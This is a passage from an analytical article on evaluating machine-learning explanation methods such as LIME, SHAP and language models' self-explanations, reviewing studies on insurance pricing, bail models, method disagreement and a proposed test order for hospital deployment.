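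Delcaillau and colleagues find the disagreement unsurprising, because the methods rest on different theories, and they recommend both for explaining prices to policyholders. However, a policyholder who wanted to pay less might conclude from LIME's chart that they should drive for some years without a claim, and from SHAP's that they should choose an older car. Neither chart shows that the change would lower the price, because an attribution isn't a counterfactual explanation. The insurer could check whether an older car would lower the price by running the model again with that change.

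Both methods attributed little of the prediction to the driver's age. This is odd, because age was one of the three most important features overall, and the model predicted many claims for 19-year-olds on average. Delcaillau and colleagues note the contradiction but don't explain it. A 19-year-old has had little time to earn a discount, so the methods may have attributed some of the effect of youth to the bonus-malus score.

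The SHAP values may also be imprecise. Nine features can appear in 362,880 orders, but according to the settings listed in the paper, the software sampled only 12 of them and used at most four other policies for comparison. Delcaillau and colleagues report that other settings didn't change the results significantly. But they give no intervals like those of BayesLIME, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between the two charts came from sampling.

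An actuary would use explanations to check whether a model has learned familiar patterns. Partial dependence plots, for example, confirmed that XGBoost had learned that the youngest and oldest drivers make the most claims. Finding such a pattern gives an actuary some reason to trust the model, while an unfamiliar one would show where to look for a fault.

These plots can also hide an effect. Delcaillau and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rises steeply with a feature in half of the cases and falls just as steeply in the other half. The plot is almost flat because it averages the two. They attribute the flatness to correlation between the features, but the features in their example are independent, so the averaging must be responsible. Drawing a separate curve for each case reveals the effect.

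Specialists can also make mistakes when they describe a chart. For example, Delcaillau and colleagues write in one sentence both that older cars have more predicted claims and that the relationship is decreasing.

### Language models: explaining their own answers

A language model's explanation of its own answer may not be faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a simulatability test with follow-up questions to check whether such explanations are informative anyway.

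The models answered yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They produced two kinds of explanation, a chain of thought and a justification written after the answer.

Hong and Roth then created follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) each wrote one set. In the other four sets, the researchers made a particular kind of change to the original question:

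- changing an assumption, for example by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if sea level were 4,000 metres higher
- replacing a word with a related one
- changing a quantity, for example from "all birds" to "some birds"
- adding context

The test with people used 50 questions with GPT-4's answers and explanations. The 28 participants were student volunteers, and most used language models often. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation. In both phases, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out what GPT-4 would answer.

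| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. With 100 questions of each type, that is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. Even if all 700 answers were independent, an accuracy of 61.4% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the improvement could well be due to chance. Their results section calls the improvement modest and uneven, but their abstract claims that explanations consistently improve accuracy.

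When the follow-up changed an assumption, participants did worse than chance (50%), even with an explanation. The instructions may have contributed, because they suggested that a reversed condition could be a reason to expect the opposite answer. If GPT-4 often gave the same answer anyway, participants who followed this advice would often have been wrong.

The instructions may also have inflated participants' confidence. They described the explanation as GPT-4's reasoning for the follow-up question, although it explained the original answer. Anyone who took this literally had good reason to be confident. Participants may also have become more confident with practice, and no group repeated the task without explanations to test for this.

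Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant used an explanation that mentioned a programme providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations contained persuasive details that did not determine GPT-4's next answer. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant expected GPT-4 to judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth observed that such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

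They also used two language models as judges, and the improvements looked much larger. Averaged over the different models and questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But unlike the human participants, these judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Overall accuracy was therefore

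$$\text{share of questions answered}\times\text{accuracy when answering}.$$

With chain-of-thought explanations and follow-ups written by GPT-4, the share of questions the weaker judge answered rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 84.3% to 88.2%. Its overall accuracy therefore rose from about 48% to about 81%. Most of this gain came from answering more questions, which would have raised overall accuracy to about 77% even if accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 84.3%.

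On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Random yes-or-no guesses would match half the time, so the model was a poor substitute for human participants. This weak agreement is also a reason for caution about the energy-forecasting experiments of Lukassen and colleagues, which relied entirely on language models as judges.

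After seeing explanations, the judges were usually less likely to predict that GPT-4 would give its original answer again on the follow-up, and often much less likely when that answer was wrong. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that explanations help to correct mistakes. But the task was to predict GPT-4's next answer, right or wrong. GPT-4 may repeat a mistake, so a judge that expects a correct answer next time may predict less accurately.

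### Why a ranking may not carry over

The table compares these results with earlier findings on chest X-rays, software for people who don't program and electricity forecasts.

| Application | Method | Criterion | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software architecture (Sutoyo and colleagues) | LIME, SHAP | Trust | Ten researchers' ratings, 1 to 5 | LIME 3.40, SHAP 3.10 |
| | | Informativeness | Same | LIME 3.30, SHAP 3.50 |
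| | | Usability, rated as accessibility | Same | LIME 4.00, SHAP 2.40 |
| Software defects (Jiarpakdee and colleagues) | LIME and others | Preference for understanding a prediction | Practitioners' opinions | LIME most preferred |
| Car insurance (Delcaillau and colleagues) | LIME, SHAP | Informativeness to a policyholder | Researchers' own comparison of one case | Different main reasons for the same prediction |
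| Language models (Hong and Roth) | Models' own explanations | Informativeness about the model | 28 volunteers' predictions of its answers | 61.4% correct without, 63.4% with |
| | | Confidence | Volunteers' ratings, 1 to 5 | 3.21 without, 4.38 with |
| Chest X-rays (Guo and colleagues) | LIME, SHAP, similar cases | Informativeness about the disease | Score of an ideal decision-maker | Similar cases more informative than LIME or SHAP |
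| Predicting which customers will leave (Abarca and colleagues) | Kernel SHAP | Usability | Share of users who completed the task | 80% |
| Electricity forecasts (Lukassen and colleagues) | SHAP values put into prose | Usefulness | Accuracy of two language models | No significant gain in four experiments, and fewer distorted inputs noticed in a fifth |

Some of these studies use the same word for different things. For the software researchers, a model was informative if it gave them enough information for a decision. Delcaillau and colleagues mean precise information about how the model reaches its decision, while Guo and colleagues measured information about whether the patient was ill. An explanation could satisfy one definition and fail the others. "Confidence" meant the model's certainty in the software study but people's own certainty in the language-model study, so the two studies'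 scores aren't comparable even though both used a five-point scale.

The type of data also affects how the methods compare. SHAP can highlight a whole phrase in a written report, which may be why some experts found it more informative than LIME, but an insurance record has no phrases to highlight. LIME's usual advantage is that its explanations are shorter, but Delcaillau and colleagues let it use all nine features of each policy, so its explanation was no shorter than SHAP's.

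The users also differed in what they knew. The ten software researchers knew what words like "decoupled" imply about a program, and could judge whether the highlighted text made sense. A policyholder may not know what a bonus-malus score is, let alone whether the model gives it too much weight. But the policyholder knows things about their own driving that the insurer doesn't, and might notice that the record contains an accident that never happened.

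In the software and language-model studies, the people who judged the explanations could rate a model's trustworthiness or predict its answers without depending on it, so a wrong prediction had no consequences for them. A software team that used the classifier to decide which part of a program to rebuild could waste months on a false alarm. The experts' average trustworthiness rating of 3.40 with LIME doesn't show that any of them would have taken that risk.

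## Which criterion should be tested first, and what do all three depend on?

A hospital or bank considering an explanation method should test informativeness before usability or trust. If the explanation is supposed to describe the model, tests of faithfulness and stability should come even earlier. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when someone reruns the method or changes the input in a way that makes no difference to the model. People can find an unfaithful explanation easy to read and trust the model because of it, so good usability and trust scores don't show that an explanation is faithful.

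### Goals that depend on other goals

Li, Xiong and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021). They argue that researchers should establish that an explanation algorithm reveals how a model makes its decisions before using its explanations to judge how interpretable the model is. They treat informativeness, plausibility and satisfaction as separate questions about whether people can understand the explanation. They group "trust" with faithfulness and robustness only because they mean trust in the algorithm, not a person's willingness to depend on the model.

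*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) develops the argument into a procedure for planning research. It criticises the habit of treating goals as equals that explanations should meet all at once, because trust and accountability rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. To work out what depends on what, researchers classify each goal along three axes:

- **Target:** what the goal applies to, which may be the model, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution.
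- **Functional role:** why someone wants it. They may want knowledge, a basis for action, protection from harm, an effect on people's understanding and experience, or a moral or legal justification.
- **Mode of justification:** how someone would defend the goal. They could appeal to measurement or proof, to its usefulness for another end, to ethics, or to a higher-order rule such as a law.

Faithfulness is a goal for the explanation method, trust is mainly a goal for people, and fairness is a goal for the model. A better explanation can therefore help reveal unfairness in the model but can't remove it.

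The researchers then draw a graph of the goals, with an arrow from one to another if it makes little sense to pursue the second before meeting the first. The arrows represent practical prerequisites, not logical or causal ones. Next, they check whether each goal has a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm that achieves it and a way to measure it. Researchers can already measure faithfulness, for example by altering inputs, but understandability and effectiveness still lack precise definitions.

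The paper contains two such graphs, one for human oversight and one for legal audits. Both rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them in an experiment. They also conflict with the paper's general guidance that goals for explanations usually presuppose goals for the model. In both graphs, the goals for explanations come first. In the oversight graph, the model's robustness depends on the robustness of its explanations. This can't be literally true, since a model can cope with unusual inputs without anyone explaining it. This dependence makes more sense if the goal is for someone to *know* that the model is robust.

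### A graph for trust, informativeness and usability

Informativeness is not in the paper's vocabulary, and its definition of usability is only "have usable systems". But the same rule for drawing arrows gives a graph for the three criteria:

$$\text{faithfulness and stability}\rightarrow\text{informativeness}\rightarrow\text{usability}\rightarrow\text{warranted trust}$$

Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether a model relies on an applicant's debts. She can't reliably learn this from a chart that misreports the effect of debt. If the chart lacks the information, a better layout won't help her find it. And if she can't find it in the time she has, it can't make her trust in the model warranted.

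The whole chain applies only when people are supposed to trust a model because an explanation showed them how it works. Similar past cases can inform a doctor without being faithful to the model, and testing can justify trust without any explanation. People can also feel trust without any of the earlier steps, so a trust questionnaire is a poor first test.

Faithfulness and stability are also separate requirements. Exact Shapley values are the same on every run, yet Létoffé and colleagues showed that they can be zero for a feature that determines the output. A faithful explanation should also sometimes change abruptly. If a model's estimate jumps when an applicant turns 30, the contribution attributed to age should jump too. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap* defines robust explanations as resilient to small changes in the input, so a faithful explanation of this model would not count as robust.

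### Matching the predictions but not the reasons

Developers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same prediction as the model when someone uses the explanation as a model in its own right:

$$\text{fidelity}=\Pr_{x\sim p}\bigl[E(x)=B(x)\bigr]$$

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave out the feature the model uses. Their proof involves two features that always have the same value. If the model uses only one and the explanation uses only the other, the model and the explanation make the same prediction in every case. Real features are rarely identical, but one can still reveal a lot about another, as a postcode can about a person's race.

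To find out how this affects trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model should use when it helps judges decide on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender. The researchers then built a readable model that used both, and three explanations of it with fidelity between 97% and 99%. Of the students, 41 each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

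| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation without race and gender | 70% |
| An explanation without race and gender, but with the criminal history they considered relevant | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The researchers chose which features the explanations included, so the experiment shows that a high-fidelity explanation can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often LIME or SHAP explanations do so by accident. The experiment's explanations also summarised the whole model, whereas LIME and SHAP explain single predictions.

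To expose the problem, someone would have had to change a defendant's recorded race, leave everything else the same and run the model again. Checking fidelity on more records of the same kind would not have exposed it. Six other students could request different explanations, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

Later studies raise similar concerns about explanations that nobody designed to mislead. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations may not reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found that explanations can themselves be biased. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites both findings.

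### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

LIME and SHAP gave different main reasons for the price of a 19-year-old's car insurance. Such conflicts seem to be common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used post hoc methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most cared whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. They didn't compare the sizes of the attributions, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

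Krishna and colleagues developed a measure for each of these concerns. Feature agreement is

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k},$$

where *T<sub>a</sub>* and *T<sub>b</sub>* are the *k* features with the largest attributions from each method, ignoring signs. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Suppose LIME's top three features for an applicant are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), while SHAP's are debt (+), income (+) and years in the job (+). Feature agreement is 2/3, sign agreement is 1/3 and rank agreement is zero.

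The researchers compared six methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For a model that sorted news by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but those from two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

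Some of these scores need to be compared with chance. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71. A score of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave were that one method was newer or had a better theory behind it, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and the law students who did so would have chosen one that hid the use of race. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had a personal rule for choosing, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring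 something such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or uncertainty, comes from these 14 people.

More recent work suggests that many disagreements are not mistakes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two methods calculate different quantities if they fill in missing features differently or compare the input with different baselines, so their results need not agree. A user should therefore check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing values in the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement to how methods fill in features and handle the joint effects of several features, and then looks for regions of the data where explanations agree.

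Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 data sets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Sex might be among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor could suspect only one of them of bias even though both made the same decision. The 76.8% includes pairs in which the third and fourth features swapped places, so many of the differences could be small. Still, a team that replaces its model can't assume that the old explanations apply to the new one.

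*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Once a developer has trained a model to produce agreement, that agreement is weaker evidence that either method is faithful.

### Should people use post hoc methods at all?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The argument shows that an explanation can't be both a complete copy of the model and simpler than it, but a partial explanation can still be accurate. For example, "If this applicant had no debt, the model's estimate would rise from 0.52 to 0.61"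 can be exactly right while leaving out almost everything else the model does. Li and colleagues require faithfulness only for the information an explanation provides, though they warn that a method could meet this requirement by providing very little.

To conclude that a bank should replace its model, Rudin must also assume that a readable model would perform well enough and that the people concerned could read it. In the car insurance study, the complex model was only slightly more accurate, and an insurer might accept that loss of accuracy for a readable model. Nearly all the law students who saw the readable model rejected it, which suggests that they could read it. The first assumption is less secure where readable models perform much worse, and the second is less secure because the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread even a readable model.

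Other critics claim that post hoc explanations give false reassurance. Hatherley and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues, who call the understanding these explanations provide "ersatz", and a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models. In a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept automated advice without checking it. The critics' argument applies to all post hoc methods only if nobody can distinguish faithful explanations from merely reassuring ones, and some tests can help with this. Li and colleagues describe how researchers randomised parts of a model and found that a few methods still gave the same explanations. Such results are a good reason to reject the methods that fail and to avoid untested ones.

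Ghassemi and colleagues also object that an accurate account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is true. A doctor would still need evidence about the patient or the model's track record.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations don't have to reproduce a model's reasoning to be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists using AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when its input does.

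This defence works only if the explanation is accurate about whatever people use it for. In one of Hatherley and colleagues' own examples, a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own job. Lack of money might be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding more money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, a loan applicant who pays off a debt because of an unfaithful chart could find that it makes no difference to the lender's decision.

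Two of their other arguments are weaker. They claim that critics hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard than human explanations, even though human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. But a hospital deciding whether to add a chart to a model's prediction has to compare the prediction with and without the chart, and the flaws of human explanations don't affect that comparison. They also suggest combining several explanations so that no single one misleads people. But if the methods calculate different quantities, their average may not answer any question a doctor has.

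### Five tiers of evidence

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu propose a framework for judging methods called TRUST, an acronym of the names of its five tiers. Each tier requires stronger independent evidence than the last:

1. **Task-aligned foundations:** the model predicts well, the explanation reflects how it does so, and the information matters to the intended users.
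2. **Rigorous epistemic grounding:** independent experts review the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls.
3. **Unifying semantic understanding:** similar inputs give similar explanations, and everyone involved understands the terms in the same way.
4. **Scope transferability:** the method works on dozens of varied tasks, including simulations where researchers know the right answer.
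5. **Targeted prospective validation:** someone acts on an explanation, for example by running a laboratory experiment, and the result confirms it.

Their main example is the iterative random forest, which biologists use to find features that act together. The software trains a random forest, then trains it again with more weight on the features that mattered most. Two features on the same path through a tree count as a possible interaction, and the software keeps only the interactions that recur when it resamples the data. Because the reweighting changes how the forest is trained, the method isn't strictly post hoc.

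The method identified 20 pairs of interacting features in fruit-fly embryos, and published experiments supported 80% of them. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed suggested genes and gene pairs without knowing which were controls. Researchers tested five of these in laboratory experiments and confirmed four. Sanchez and Yu rate the method "robust" on tiers 1, 3 and 5 and "partial" on tiers 2 and 4.

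This is a demonstration of the framework more than an independent test of it. Yu helped develop iterative random forests, and the framework's principles came from that work. The fruit-fly experiments were already in the literature, so they don't meet the requirement that someone act on the explanation and then check the result. The heart experiments do meet it, but with only five tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

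Another of Sanchez and Yu's examples suggests that a method can reach the top tier without fully meeting the lower ones. Generative causal testing uses a language model to summarise which ideas activate a region of the brain, then checks the summary by playing newly written stories to people in a scanner. They rate it "robust" on tier 5 but "partial" on the first four tiers, partly because the summary can oversimplify what the model computes. The scans can confirm a claim about the brain even if the summary misrepresents the model. A bank that wants to understand its own model can't rely on that kind of confirmation.

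### Explanation methods as diagnostic tools

A more modest proposal is to treat each explanation method as a diagnostic tool that can detect some problems but not others. Researchers and users would first replace a broad aim such as "trust" or "debugging" with a specific question, such as whether a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes. After checking that simpler tools, such as the model's confidence, can't answer it, they would choose a method, test its faithfulness, and separately test whether people can use it to answer the question.

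The researchers can learn a method's limits by trying it on models whose faults are known. They could train some loan models that rely on postcodes and others that don't, then count how many of each the method flags. Suppose it flags 90% of the models that rely on postcodes and 20% of those that don't. If 10 models out of 100 rely on postcodes, the method will flag 9 of them and 18 of the other 90. Only a third of its warnings will be right, which the bank should know before it rebuilds a model.

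This approach suits a bank or hospital with a particular decision to make, because it produces error rates for that decision. TRUST is more suitable for judging whether a method deserves wide use, especially in science, where researchers can test the method's suggestions in a laboratory. However, its order is inefficient for a single application, because experts review the explanations at tier 2 and repeated runs don't come until tier 3. A computer can repeat an explanation overnight, so it would be wasteful to ask specialists to review explanations before checking whether they might change between runs.

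### A test order for one method

Suppose a hospital is considering SHAP charts for the model that predicts whether patients will deteriorate overnight. The hospital claims the charts will help doctors notice when a prediction depends on a wrong measurement, such as the potassium reading from a spoiled blood sample.

| Step | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithfulness | Explain a readable model with known effects; alter inputs to the real model; randomise the real model | The charts misstate the known effects or the response to altered inputs, or barely change when the model is randomised |
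| 2. Stability | Repeat the explanation of the same patient with different random samples | The leading features keep changing even with the largest sample the hospital has time for |
| 3. Informativeness | Plant errors in old records and measure how well the charts identify the affected estimates | The charts add nothing to the patient's record, the prediction and what doctors already notice |
| 4. Usability | Give doctors thirty seconds to find the measurement behind an estimate | Doctors can't find it in time, even after a redesign |
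| 5. Reliance | Compare decisions with real charts, placebic charts and no charts | Real charts do no better than placebic ones, or do more harm than good |

Cost is one reason to test faithfulness first. Suppose the faithfulness test costs £2,000 and 40% of methods fail it, while a trial with doctors costs £100,000 and 50% fail. If the two results are unrelated, testing faithfulness first costs an average of £62,000 per method, because only 60% of methods go on to the trial. Running the trial first costs an average of £101,000.

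The order also makes the results easier to interpret. If the hospital ran the trial without the earlier tests and doctors' decisions didn't improve, it wouldn't know whether the charts were wrong, redundant or too hard to read. If their decisions did improve, the benefit would be real even if the charts were unfaithful. But the hospital couldn't claim that the charts worked by showing how the model reached its estimates, because random highlights also improved people's judgements of hotel reviews.

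At the first step, the hospital should change related measurements separately as well as together, because if they always change together, it may not be able to tell which one the model uses. Some of the altered records will describe patients who could not exist. These records can still help show which measurements the model uses, but the hospital shouldn't use them to judge how accurate the model will be on real patients.

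The second step needs a baseline for random variation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's explanations of the same input varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Grouping ages into bands seemed to change LIME's explanations very little, but for most groupings, running LIME again changed them more. LIME may therefore have looked robust only because its random variation hid the effect of grouping. The hospital should first measure how much the charts vary when the method is rerun on the same patient record, then test the effect of small changes to that record.

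Failure at the fourth step is a reason to try redesigning the chart before abandoning it. If the hospital replaces forty bars with five, though, it should repeat the informativeness test, because the new chart may no longer show the potassium reading.

For the final trial, the hospital should use past cases, so that no patient's care depends on a placebic chart. It should count a chart as helpful when doctors question an estimate with a planted error, whatever later happened to the patient. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of faulty estimates that doctors accept, the hospital needs about 350 faulty estimates in each group if every judgement is independent, and more if not. If one estimate in five contains a planted error, each group needs at least about 1,750 cases.
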